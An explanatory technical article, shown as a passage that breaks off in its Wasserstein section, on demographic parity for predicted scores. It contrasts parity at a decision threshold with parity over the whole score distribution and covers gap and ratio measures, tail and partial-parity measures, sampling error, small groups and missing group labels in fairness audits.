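# Demographic parity in predicted scores: the whole distribution and the scores that trigger decisions

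## Scores, decision thresholds and demographic parity

Demographic parity is a criterion for comparing how a scoring or decision system treats different groups of people. In its most common form, it requires the system to select the same share of every group. For example, an employer that interviews 20% of the men who apply should also interview 20% of the women. The criterion does not depend on whether those people later turn out to be good employees. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), an overview of such criteria, lists statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness as other names for it.

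Many systems give each person a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody then acts on the high scores. There are two ways to check such a system for parity. One compares the groups' scores over the whole range, and the other compares only the share of each group that scores high enough to trigger action. A system can pass one check and fail the other, and sometimes the two checks give different results about which group is worse off.

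### From a person's data to an action

A *score* is the number a model assigns to a person, such as a predicted risk or suitability. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, use the example of a system that screens job applicants. The firm has records of candidates it interviewed in the past: facts about each one, and whether that person got an offer. A learning algorithm looks for weights on those facts that make the weighted sum high for candidates who got offers and low for the rest. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes the sum z into a number between 0 and 1, so that a sum of 0.4 becomes a score of about 0.60. For a new applicant, the score estimates the probability that an interview would end in an offer. (This is not the same as the probability of doing the job well. The model learned from recruiters' past decisions, and if the recruiters had odd tastes, so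 will the scores.)

The firm picks a *decision threshold*, also called a cut-off, and interviews every applicant who scores above it. If it has only twenty interview slots, it may set the threshold so that twenty applicants pass. Otherwise the threshold usually depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that a threshold of 1/2 on the probability minimises errors when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that the threshold should move when they are not. In their lending example, a bad loan costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. If an applicant repays with probability p, the lender expects to gain p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. In either case the threshold is not part of the model, so the firm or lender can change it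 without changing any scores.

An insurer can score claims for the risk of fraud in the same way. A learning algorithm finds the weights from past claims and a record of which ones investigators found to be fraudulent, and every new claim gets a score. Claims above, say, 0.80 go to an investigator, and payment stops in the meantime. Selection was a benefit in the hiring case, but here it is a burden, because an honest claimant whose score is above the threshold has to wait for the money and answer an investigator's questions. The group with grounds for complaint is therefore the one selected at the higher rate, whereas in hiring it is the one selected at the lower rate. Since the arithmetic is identical in both cases, the difference between two groups can't be interpreted without knowing how selection affects people.

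Scores can also run in opposite directions, which can cause confusion, as Charpentier (2022) points out in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*. FICO-type consumer credit scores, the best-known American kind, rise as the risk of default falls, while a modelled probability of default rises with the risk. Modellers add to the confusion by often calling the undesirable outcome (default, fraud) the "positive" one. The simplest remedy is to flip any score that runs the wrong way, so that scores above the threshold always trigger action. The definitions below assume this.

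### Groups, selection rates and the CDF

Write S for the score, t for the threshold and G for a protected attribute such as sex or race. A *group* is the set of people who share one value of that attribute:

group a = all people with G = a

Each person belongs to exactly one group. An analyst interested in both sex and race can treat each combination of the two as a group. Hiding G from the model does not make the groups' scores equal, because other facts about a person carry much of the same information. For example, Barocas and colleagues mention that visiting Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female when they wrote. One such correlation is useless for guessing a person's sex, but a model can combine the many correlations in a browsing history.

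The *selection rate* is the share of a group whose scores lie above the threshold:

r_a(t) = P(S > t | G = a)

The right-hand side is the share of people in group a with a score above t. Charpentier uses a toy data set of 24 people. For one value of t, 2 of the 8 people in one group and 12 of the 16 in the other score above t, so the selection rates are 25% and 75%.

The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, gives the share of the group at or below each score:

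F_a(t) = P(S ≤ t | G = a)

Everyone is either above t or not, so r_a(t) = 1 − F_a(t). A group's CDF therefore gives its selection rate at every possible threshold.

Barocas and colleagues plot CDFs of real credit scores, and the curves differ strongly by race. The US Federal Reserve assembled the scores for a report to Congress, and they are rescaled to run from 0 (least creditworthy) to 100. The data cover 174,047 people with both a score and a repayment record, of whom 133,165 are White, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian.

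### Parity at one threshold and at every threshold

*Weak demographic parity* holds when all groups have the same selection rate at one given threshold t:

P(S > t | G = a) = P(S > t | G = b) for all groups a and b

*Strong demographic parity* holds when all groups have the same distribution of scores, and hence the same selection rate wherever the threshold falls:

F_a(t) = F_b(t) for all groups a and b and every t

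The strong version implies the weak one, but not the other way round. An example with ten invented job applicants, five in each group, shows this. Their scores run from 0 to 100.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Above 50? | Above 60? | Above 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 91 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | 84 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | B | 74 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | B | 66 | yes | yes | no |
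| 5 | B | 58 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | B | 55 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | A | 47 | no | no | no |
| 8 | A | 38 | no | no | no |
| 9 | B | 29 | no | no | no |
| 10 | A | 22 | no | no | no |
| **Selection rate, group A** | | | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Selection rate, group B** | | | 80% | 40% | 0% |

With the threshold at 60, the firm interviews two people from each group and weak parity holds exactly. If the firm raises the threshold to 80, both interviews go to group A. If it lowers the threshold to 50, group B's selection rate is twice group A's. The model and the applicants are the same in each case, but parity depends on the threshold because the two distributions have different shapes, with group A's scores at the extremes and most of group B's in the middle.

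The example also shows that comparing averages can miss a difference in decisions. Both groups in the table have a mean score of exactly 56.4, but the selection rate is 40% for one group and zero for the other. Charpentier calls equality of mean scores "weak" demographic fairness, and so does *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023), which reserves "strong" for equality of the whole distribution. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit for measuring such gaps, likewise offers a comparison of average predictions as one way to think about parity when the prediction is a number. "Weak" parity can therefore mean either equal mean scores or equal selection rates at a threshold, and a system can have either property without the other.

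Strong parity guarantees equal selection rates only if everyone faces the same threshold. As Barocas and colleagues note, a decision maker who sets a different threshold for each group may undo that parity.

### Criteria that use the true outcome

The formulas so far contain scores, groups and thresholds, but not Y, the true outcome that the score is supposed to predict (Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified, or the claim is fraudulent). An analyst can therefore check demographic parity on the day the scores come out, without waiting to learn who was qualified. For the same reason, parity can hold while the system treats the qualified members of two groups quite differently.

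In an example from Google's *Fairness*, a set of teaching pages for people who build models, a university admits 16 of 80 applicants from a majority group and 4 of 20 from a minority group. Both selection rates are 20%, so weak parity holds. But 35 of the majority applicants and 15 of the minority applicants are qualified. All the admitted students are qualified, so the university admits 46% of qualified majority applicants (16 of 35) but only 27% of qualified minority applicants (4 of 15).

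The number that makes the difference here is the *base rate*, the share of a group that truly has the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | G = a)

It is 44% in the majority group (35 of 80) and 75% in the minority group (15 of 20). Because the groups have equal selection rates but different base rates, a larger share of the minority's qualified applicants is rejected.

Two other criteria bring Y in. *Equalized odds* requires equal selection rates among people with the same true outcome, whatever their group:

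P(S > t | Y = y, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = y, G = b) for y = 0 and y = 1

*Calibration* requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every score s

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are easy to confuse because defenders of each say that it treats the groups alike. Demographic parity compares whole groups, equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, and calibration compares people with the same score.

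### Where the criterion came from

Psychologists who worked on educational and employment tests had formulated most of the current fairness criteria by the 1970s. Barocas and colleagues trace independence between score and group to a 1971 paper by Richard Darlington, who stated it as one of four criteria expressed in terms of correlations. Computer scientists later rediscovered these ideas. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) observed that a model trained on data with an undesirable dependency will reproduce it in its predictions. They proposed two ways to find an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, a task that much later work took up, and tested both on data.

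Dwork, Hardt and colleagues put the criterion in the form most people now know in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011; conference version 2012). Under statistical parity, the people who receive a given classification have the same demographic make-up as the population as a whole. They thought this "insufficient by itself" and built their paper around a different principle, that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. Their formal definition of statistical parity also covers more than yes-or-no decisions. It compares two groups' probabilities over any set of possible outcomes and allows a discrepancy of up to ε. If the outcomes are "select" and "reject", the discrepancy is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. The same formula becomes strong demographic parity when the outcomes are the possible values of a score and ε is zero. The 2011 definition therefore already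 included the stronger notion, but the applications that followed were mostly about decisions.

Two papers made the step to whole score distributions explicit in 2019. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, began from the problem in the table above: a model adjusted to satisfy parity at one threshold need not satisfy it at another. They also objected to a common shortcut. Equal selection rates are awkward to impose while a model is learning, so researchers had often required equal mean scores instead. Jiang and colleagues asked for independence between the score itself and the group, and they called this strong demographic parity. (The title refers to a distance between distributions, which they used to measure departures from it.)

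Agarwal and colleagues arrived at the same condition from the way organisations use scores. Practitioners often resist tools that hand down a yes or no, because such tools limit their autonomy, and prefer a score that they can weigh for themselves. The developer may then have no idea where the threshold will be, or whether there will be a fixed one at all. Their definition accordingly asks for equal shares at or above every possible cut-off z:

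P(S ≥ z | G = a) = P(S ≥ z) for every group a and every z

This formula uses "at or above" where the earlier ones use "above", but requiring it to hold at every threshold is still equivalent to requiring equal CDFs. If a score meets this condition, any yes-or-no rule that applies the same threshold to every group will also satisfy parity. Developers who don't know which threshold will be used therefore have a strong reason to want the stronger condition.

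The case for equalising the whole distribution weakens once the threshold is known, and some recent work has returned to particular thresholds. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that full equality of distributions is often too restrictive and can greatly reduce accuracy, partly because it forces changes in parts of the score range that are irrelevant to the fairness concern. They require the groups' CDFs to agree only at finitely many chosen scores, such as the cut-off for approving a loan. Choosing one score gives weak parity at that threshold, and adding more brings the constraint closer to strong parity.

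## Measuring the gap at and above the threshold

### Which scores lead to action

Before measuring the gap among scores that lead to action, an auditor has to find out which scores those are. This is easy with a fixed cut-off. If a lender approves everyone above 0.86, the action region runs from 0.86 to the top of the scale. The auditor should record the cut-off, any dates when it changed, whether a score of exactly 0.86 passes, and how many people in each group the lender scored and approved. Withdrawn applications should be recorded separately, because leaving them out changes the denominator of the approval rate.

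If the number of places is fixed, the cut-off depends on the patients in the pool. A clinic with room for 200 patients takes the 200 with the highest predicted risk, so its cut-off is the score of the lowest-scoring patient admitted. The record should give the number of places, the size and make-up of the pool, the cut-off each time, and how the clinic broke ties. With 200 places and 2,000 patients, the overall selection rate is 10%, so one group's rate can rise only if another's falls.

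The same system can pass a parity test at a fixed cut-off and fail it when the number of places is fixed. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, used a language model to guess from 20,000 census records whether each person had a job, and counted a gap of more than 5 points between men and women as a failure. In the standard 32-bit number format, the model selected 44.7% of the records with a gap of 5.67 points, so it failed. In an 8-bit format most scores rose, so the same cut-off selected 54.4%, and the gap fell to 4.17 points, which passed. When they limited the 8-bit version to the number of people the 32-bit version had selected, the gap was 5.41 points, so it failed.

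Some organisations use several tiers. Suppose an insurer asks for extra documents when a claim's fraud score is above 0.6 and sends an investigator when it is above 0.9. The auditor should record each group's selection rate at both boundaries, because equal shares in the middle tier can hide a gap. Suppose 10% of group A score above 0.6 and 2% above 0.9, while the figures for group B are 14% and 6%. Then 8% of each group falls in the middle tier, but group B is worse off, with a selection rate 4 percentage points higher at both boundaries.

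The hardest case is a score that a human reviewer reads and weighs, since there may be no cut-off. The auditor then needs to know, for each person, what score the reviewer saw and what the reviewer did, and can work out how often reviewers act at each score. Suppose they investigate no claims up to 0.6, half of those between 0.6 and 0.8, and all of those above 0.8, whatever the claimant's group. A group's investigation rate is then the average of its selection rates at 0.6 and 0.8, and the gap in investigations is the average of the gaps at those two scores. More generally, the scores that matter are the ones where reviewers' behaviour changes. But if reviewers treat two groups differently at the same score, the scores explain only part of the gap, and the auditor has to measure the difference in actions directly.

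### Gap or ratio

At a given threshold t, an auditor can subtract one selection rate from another or divide one by the other:

selection-rate gap = r_a(t) − r_b(t)

impact ratio = lowest selection rate / highest selection rate

With more than two groups, the usual gap is the highest rate minus the lowest. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the equation that connects the gap with the ratio:

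1 − impact ratio = gap / highest selection rate

The gap cannot exceed the highest group's selection rate, because the lowest rate is at least zero. Any system that selects under 5% of every group will therefore meet a 5-point tolerance, even if it selects 4% of men and no women. In practice, many of the systems that people worry about, such as fraud detection, select very few people. One model that Zhang and Chu tested selected 0.094% of 75,763 records, or about 71 people. If half the records were men's and half were women's, and all 71 people selected were men, the gap would still be only about 0.2 points.

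The ratio has no such ceiling, but it has a blind spot at the other end of the scale:

| Rate, group A | Rate, group B | Gap | Impact ratio | Same ratio for rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 4 points | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0% | 4 points | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 points | 0.96 | 0.20 |

In the last row, nearly everyone is selected and the impact ratio looks excellent, yet members of group B are rejected five times as often. The ratio depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections, but the size of the gap is the same either way. Where selection is common, as in mortgage lending, it is worth computing the ratio both ways.

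Yeh and colleagues come down on the side of the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. Their argument is that a ratio close to 1 forces the gap to be small, whereas a small gap is compatible with almost any ratio. They also asked five sets of authors who had used one of the two measures why they had chosen it. All five had used the difference, because earlier papers had. (Their experiments concern error rates and accuracy rather than selection rates, but the algebra is the same.)

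The gap is worth keeping mainly because it converts directly into a number of people. In a group of 50,000 applicants, a gap of 1 percentage point means 500 fewer interviews than the group would get at the other group's rate. A ratio of 0.5 could mean 500 fewer interviews or five, depending on the selection rates. The ratio is also erratic when very few people are selected and undefined when nobody is. Both measures come from the same four counts, the numbers scored and selected in each group, so an auditor can publish the counts and report both.

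An auditor should not carry a tolerance over between the gap and the impact ratio. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for employment selection, as a limit of 0.2 on the gap. The rule concerns impact ratios below 0.8, and by the equation above, the two limits coincide only when the highest rate is 100%. With selection rates of 15% and 3%, the gap is 0.12, which is within the 0.2 limit, but the impact ratio is 0.2, well below 0.8.

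### Measures that cover a region of scores

A gap at one threshold says nothing about what happens when the threshold moves, and cut-offs do move. A hospital that monitors patients above a risk of 0.7 may have to raise the bar to 0.8 when beds are short. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, deal with this by comparing groups everywhere above a chosen score c. Their measure is the *tail gap*:

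tail gap = the largest |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| over all pairs of groups and all t ≥ c

Since the selection rate is 1 − F, the tail gap is the largest selection-rate gap at any threshold from c upwards. If c is the bottom of the scale, the tail gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap at any threshold on the scale.

The corresponding requirement is *demographic parity tails*. It has two parts:

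F_a(t) = F_b(t) for all groups a and b and every t ≥ c

F_a(c) = p for every group a

The share of each group scoring c or less is p, so the second line fixes the share of people in the action region. A hospital that can monitor 5% of its patients would set p to 0.95. Le Nhat and colleagues also define a relaxed version that drops the second line, so p can take any value. The tail gap is zero exactly when this relaxed version holds.

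The ten job applicants from the table in the previous section show how the tail gap differs from the gap at one threshold. The two groups' selection rates are equal at a cut-off of 60 but are 40% and zero at 80, so the tail gap from 60 upwards is 40 points. However, the tail gap still can't exceed the highest selection rate at c, because selection rates can only fall as the threshold rises. If the system selects under 5% of every group at c, it will meet a 5-point tolerance on the tail gap too.

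*Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the region by rank instead of by score. A person's rank is the share of their own group that scores higher. The auditor chooses an interval of ranks from u to v and compares the scores of the people in that interval across groups. *Partial demographic parity* holds if their scores have the same distribution in every group. With an interval from 0 to 20%, for example, the top fifth of each group must have the same distribution of scores, while the other four fifths may differ in any way. *Weak partial demographic parity* requires only that, among the people in the interval, the same share of each group scores above one given threshold. The paper was presented at a statistics conference in 2026 as *Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints*.

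Regions set by score and regions set by rank can contain different people. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and group B's from 0 to 80. The region above 80 contains 20% of group A and nobody from group B, so the tail gap is 20 percentage points. The top fifth of each group covers scores from 80 to 100 in group A and from 64 to 80 in group B. These slices don't overlap, and the partial measure takes its maximum value of 1. If the cut-off is fixed at 80, the region above 80 is the more natural choice, since nobody in group B's slice will be selected.

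A clinic that takes the top 10% of its whole pool applies one cut-off to everyone, and that cut-off usually falls at different ranks in different groups. A fixed number of places therefore doesn't by itself justify using within-group ranks. They are more useful for checking whether the highest-ranked members of each group receive similar scores.

The two kinds of region agree in a special case. Charpentier and colleagues note that, when scores are continuous and have no empty stretches near the cut-off, 90% of a group scores z or less exactly when the group's 90th percentile is z. If every group has the same share above c and the same distribution beyond it, the groups' top slices match. So parity tails with p = 0.9 amounts to partial parity on the top 10%, provided c marks off the top 10% in every group. When parity fails, the two measures can differ greatly, as they do for the evenly spread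 scores.

### How a violation can disappear

The weak partial measure can miss a large disparity altogether. Take a group with selection rate r. Its selected members occupy the ranks from 0 to r, and the measure looks only at the ranks from u to v. The part of the slice above the threshold is therefore the overlap between these two intervals. It has length zero if r is below u, length r − u if r lies between u and v, and length v − u if r is above v. Dividing by the length of the slice and comparing two groups gives:

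weak partial gap = |clip(r_a) − clip(r_b)| / (v − u)

where clip(r) raises any rate below u to u and lowers any rate above v to v. This is a rearrangement of a lemma that He and colleagues prove.

If the interval runs from 5% to 30% and the system selects 4% of one group and 1% of the other, both rates clip to 5%. The measure is then zero, even though the system selects members of one group four times as often. The measure is also zero when both rates are above the interval. For example, rates of 40% and 32% both clip to 30%.

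He et al. advise users who have no particular interval in mind to consider those that cover the historical selection rate and choose the one where an unconstrained model looks most unfair. That would rule out 5% to 30% for a system selecting 1% to 4%. But an interval that covers the overall rate can still hide part of the gap. Suppose a majority group makes up five sixths of the pool and has a selection rate of 7%, while the minority's rate is 1%. The overall rate is 6%, which the interval covers, but the minority's rate is clipped to 5%, so the measured gap is 2 points instead of 6. Starting the interval at zero avoids this problem at the low end. If the interval runs from zero to the highest group's selection rate, the weak partial gap is the ordinary gap divided by that rate, or 1 minus the impact ratio.

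Charpentier and colleagues propose requiring parity at a short list of scores. This suits the insurer with two tiers, who would list 0.6 and 0.9. In the basic version, each group must have the same share above each listed score as the whole population. A stricter version also sets that share, for example by requiring that 25% of every group pass. A third version requires equal CDFs throughout a range between two scores and fixes the shares at its ends. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a badly chosen list can hide disparities at other scores, and they recommend publishing the list and testing how the result changes with other choices.

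There is also a small trap in comparing each group with the whole population, because the population includes the group. With two groups of equal size and rates of 4% and 1%, the overall rate is 2.5%, and each group is only 1.5 points away from it. The same two selection rates thus give very different-looking numbers:

| Measure | Value when the rates are 4% and 1% |
|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | 3 points |
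| Impact ratio | 0.25 |
| Tail gap from the threshold up | between 3 and 4 points |
| Distance from the overall rate, equal-sized groups | 1.5 points |
| Weak partial gap, ranks 0 to 4% | 0.75 |
| Weak partial gap, ranks 0 to 30% | 0.10 |
| Weak partial gap, ranks 5% to 30% | 0 |

A reported value is hard to interpret without the selection rates behind it, and harder still without the interval.

### Sampling error

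An auditor who has every decision from last year can calculate that year's gap exactly. But auditors usually want to know how the system treats the kind of people it scores in general. Last year's gap is only an estimate of that, and it is often a poor estimate when selections are rare.

Suppose a system scores 1,000 people in each of two groups and selects 20 from one and 10 from the other. The gap is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 2.1 points. The impact ratio is 0.5. Its interval is usually computed on the logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

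√(1/10 − 1/1,000 + 1/20 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.385

Multiplying and dividing 0.5 by e^(1.96 × 0.385) gives an interval of about 0.24 to 1.06. The data are compatible both with one group being selected four times as often as the other and with exact parity.

The choice of formula can change the conclusion. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval that is symmetric around the estimated ratio. For the same counts, this interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.88, which seems to rule out parity. But it relies on a large-sample approximation, and only ten people were selected. The logarithmic interval allows for the skew in the ratio's sampling distribution, which arises because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise a long way. The interval for the gap includes zero, which also supports the more cautious reading.

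Regional measures need a statement about many thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality supplies one. With 95% confidence, a group's true CDF lies everywhere within a distance ε of the observed one, where n is the number of people in the group and

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

For 1,000 people, the band extends about 4.3 points on either side. It is useful in the middle of the scale but nearly useless for rare selections. A group with an observed selection rate of 2% could have a true rate anywhere from 0 to 6.3%, whereas an ordinary interval for that one threshold extends only about 0.9 points either way. The band has the same width everywhere, so it must be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest.

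For a tail gap, it is better to resample the data and recompute the measure each time. The tail gap is the largest of many differences, so chance alone makes it positive. The auditor therefore also needs to know how large it would be without any real disparity, and can estimate this by shuffling the group labels a few thousand times and recomputing the gap after each shuffle.

The number of people needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for planning an audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 1%, an auditor needs about 2,300 people per group. Showing that this gap exceeds a tolerance of half a percentage point takes four times as many, about 9,300 per group. Checking parity takes fewer people than checking criteria that use the true outcome.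 In Singh and colleagues' example with income data, comparing true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people.

A non-significant result doesn't establish parity, since it may only mean that the sample was small. To establish parity, an auditor should use an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is too wide, the test can pass a system with a large relative difference between groups. For the system that selected 20 people from one group and 10 from the other, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the groups count as equivalent, although one was selected at half the rate of the other.

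Often the data do not settle whether a gap is above or below a given limit. Zhang and Chu measured a gap of 5.67 points with an interval of 4.3 to 7.0, so 20,000 records were not enough to show whether the gap was above or below 5 points. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticises most audits that report uncertainty for stopping there, leaving open whether the organisation should correct the system, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing.

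### Small and intersecting groups

Looking at combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, can reveal a disparity that neither attribute shows alone, but it also produces small groups. Zhang and Chu include only groups with at least 100 records. That minimum is sensible for many purposes, but at a selection rate of 2%, a group of 100 has only two selected members, and one more or one fewer changes the rate by one percentage point.

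Ferrara and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it. If there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, they use the usual large-sample interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, starting with all combinations of rates as equally plausible, updating on the counts, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. The example with 20 and 10 selected people would need the Bayesian method.

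They also calculate the smallest group in which a disadvantage could be detected. If a system rejects 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members before even the rejection of all of them is statistical evidence that the group is at a disadvantage. A group of 35 treated like everyone else would have all its members rejected about one time in 40, because 0.9^35 is about 0.025. If the system rejects 98% of people, the group needs about 183 members.

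It is much easier to show that a small group is selected too often than too rarely. If a fraud model flags 2% of claimants, the probability that it would flag two or more members of a group of ten by chance is only 1.6%. An excessive burden on a small group is therefore easier to demonstrate than a shortfall in a benefit.

Ferrara and colleagues discuss and reject handling small groups by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. This weighting shrinks real gaps as well as noisy ones. If a system selects half of everyone else and nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, the weighted gap is only half a percentage point.

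Another mistake, when there are many groups, is to pick the largest gap and test it as if it were the only comparison. Six groups make 15 pairs, and the largest of 15 gaps will often look significant by chance. An auditor can correct for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of pairs. The worst-off group can also change between runs of an audit. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared runs of the same audit that differed only in the random seed, which also affected which records were sampled. The combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed in 58% of comparisons. Tomar measured accuracy rather than selection rates, but a ranking of noisy selection rates is unstable in the same way.

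### Missing group labels

Measuring these gaps requires knowing which group each person belongs to. As Tomar notes, most institutions that run audits have incomplete records of this, because they never asked, people declined to answer, or their files conflict.

For example, a system scores 2,000 people and selects 30. Group labels are available for 1,600 of them: 800 in group A, of whom 16 were selected, and 800 in group B, of whom 8 were selected. The other 400 people, 6 of them selected, have no label. Among labelled people, the selection rates are 2% for group A and 1% for group B. If all 6 unlabelled selected people belong to group A and the other 394 to group B, the rates are 2.7% and 0.7%. If the 6 belong to group B and the 394 to group A, the rates are 1.3% and 1.7%. With a fifth of the labels missing, the data alone can't establish which group is selected more often, even before accounting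 for sampling error. These extremes are unlikely, but they are quick to compute and show how much the result depends on assumptions about the missing labels.

Missing labels are harmless if, within each group, selected and rejected people are equally likely to have a label. Often they aren't, since an employer may learn people's sex or ethnicity only at an interview. If 90% of a group's selected members have a label but only 60% of the rest do, a true selection rate of 2% will look like 3%.

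Many researchers infer missing group labels from information such as names or addresses. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the score, they shrink the measured gap. For example, with two groups of equal size and 10% of each assigned to the other, rates of 2% and 1% become 1.9% and 1.1%, which makes the gap a fifth smaller. If the errors are related to the score, the measured gap may be too large or too small.

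Tomar's own experiment addresses a narrower question. He hid labels from the methods that train and correct a model, but kept them for measuring the results. The recommended correction method changed in 37% of comparisons, fewer than the 54% in which it changed when he reran the audit with all labels present. That difference is a good reason to publish such a baseline, but the experiment doesn't show that a gap can be measured reliably when the labels are missing from the measurement itself.

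Labels can also be complete but unsuited to the question. In the mortgage data that Zhang and Chu used, 29,982 of 69,370 test applications have the sex category "joint" because the applicant and co-applicant differ in sex. One model failed equalized odds because of the difference between joint applications and women's, but it passed when only men's and women's applications were compared.

### People close to the threshold

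Even with good labels and a large sample, people who score close to the threshold can make the gap unstable. Raising the threshold slightly excludes the people in each group who scored just above it. If group A has a larger share of its members there than group B, A's selection rate falls more and the gap changes. The gap is therefore worth computing at a few thresholds on either side of the official one.

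The difficulty is greater when the question concerns the population rather than a particular model. In *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) ask whether decisions based on the true probabilities of an outcome would differ between groups. The true probabilities are unknown, so the auditor has to estimate them. There is a standard way to correct for estimation errors when comparing average probabilities, but it isn't available when comparing shares above a threshold, where a tiny error can move a person from 0.499 to 0.501 and change the decision. The paper's confidence intervals for the threshold comparison are valid only if few people lie close to the threshold and the estimates are accurate enough. Rudoler and colleagues say they did not verify these conditions for their own two data sets.

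An auditor of a deployed model avoids this problem, since the model's actual scores lead to decisions, right or wrong. But those scores also depend on the computer that produces them. Zhang and Chu found that a slight change in rounding altered 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions, all close to the threshold. The change altered none of the verdicts in their planned tests, but when they weighted the records to represent the population, it moved one gap from 4.999 to 5.01 points and turned a pass into a failure. The 8-bit format altered up to 4.1% of decisions on one task. An audit should therefore use scores from the system as it runs in practice, and treat a result this close to the tolerance as undecided.

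## Measuring the gap over the whole score range

To use the measures in the previous section, an auditor needs at least a rough idea of which scores lead to action. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, point out in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2024) that a company that sells scores to others may not have this information. Some scores are used to set a price, so no threshold applies to them. In either case, an auditor can compare the groups' whole score distributions in several ways.

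A toy example in *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how the measures differ. Group A has five people, who score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Group B has six people, who all score 0.5. The formulas below assume scores between 0 and 1.

### Means, largest gaps and densities

The simplest measure compares averages:

mean gap = |mean score of group a − mean score of group b|

The mean gap, the difference between the two groups' mean scores, runs from 0 to 1. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) notes that most earlier work measured departures from parity by this gap or by the ratio of the two means. In the example both means are 0.5, so the mean gap is zero, but four of the five people in group A score below everyone in group B.

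The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest selection-rate gap at any threshold:

KS distance = the largest |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| over all t

The KS distance also runs from 0 to 1, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. A threshold of 0.45 selects 20% of group A and all of group B, so the KS distance in the example is 0.8. But it doesn't show how many thresholds have a large gap. If everyone in one group scored 0.50 and everyone in the other 0.51, the KS distance would be 1, although only thresholds in that narrow interval separate the groups.

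A threshold always selects everyone above some score. *Total variation* allows any set of scores C:

total variation = the largest |P(S in C | G = a) − P(S in C | G = b)| over all C

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and is never smaller than the KS distance. In the example it is 1, because everyone in group B scores 0.5 and nobody in group A does. Dwork and colleagues used this comparison in their 2011 definition of statistical parity. The measure suits systems whose decision rule isn't a simple cut-off, such as one where a lender sends applicants with middling scores to a human reviewer.

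If the scores have smooth density curves, total variation is half the area between them. Han and colleagues use the whole area, which they call ABPC (area between probability density function curves):

ABPC = ∫₀¹ |f_a(x) − f_b(x)| dx

Here f_a(x) is the density of group a's scores at x, and the area ranges from 0 to 2. Han and colleagues also call this area total variation, but *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses that name for the version that ranges from 0 to 1, so a reported total variation could be on either scale.

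To measure the gap between densities, an auditor first has to smooth a list of scores into a curve, and the result depends on the amount of smoothing. Han and colleagues also show that the estimate improves more slowly with sample size than one based on CDFs.

ABPC also does not depend on how far apart the differing scores are. Suppose two groups have identical scores, except that 10% of the first group score 0.90 and the corresponding 10% of the second score 0.75. ABPC is then 0.2. If the 10% in the second group scored 0.85 instead, ABPC would still be 0.2, although far fewer thresholds would separate them from their counterparts. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, use a similar case to argue for a measure that does depend on distance.

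### The Wasserstein distance

To compute the 1-Wasserstein distance, order each group from lowest to highest score and pair people at the same rank. The distance is the average difference within pairs:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |Q_a(u) − Q_b(u)| du

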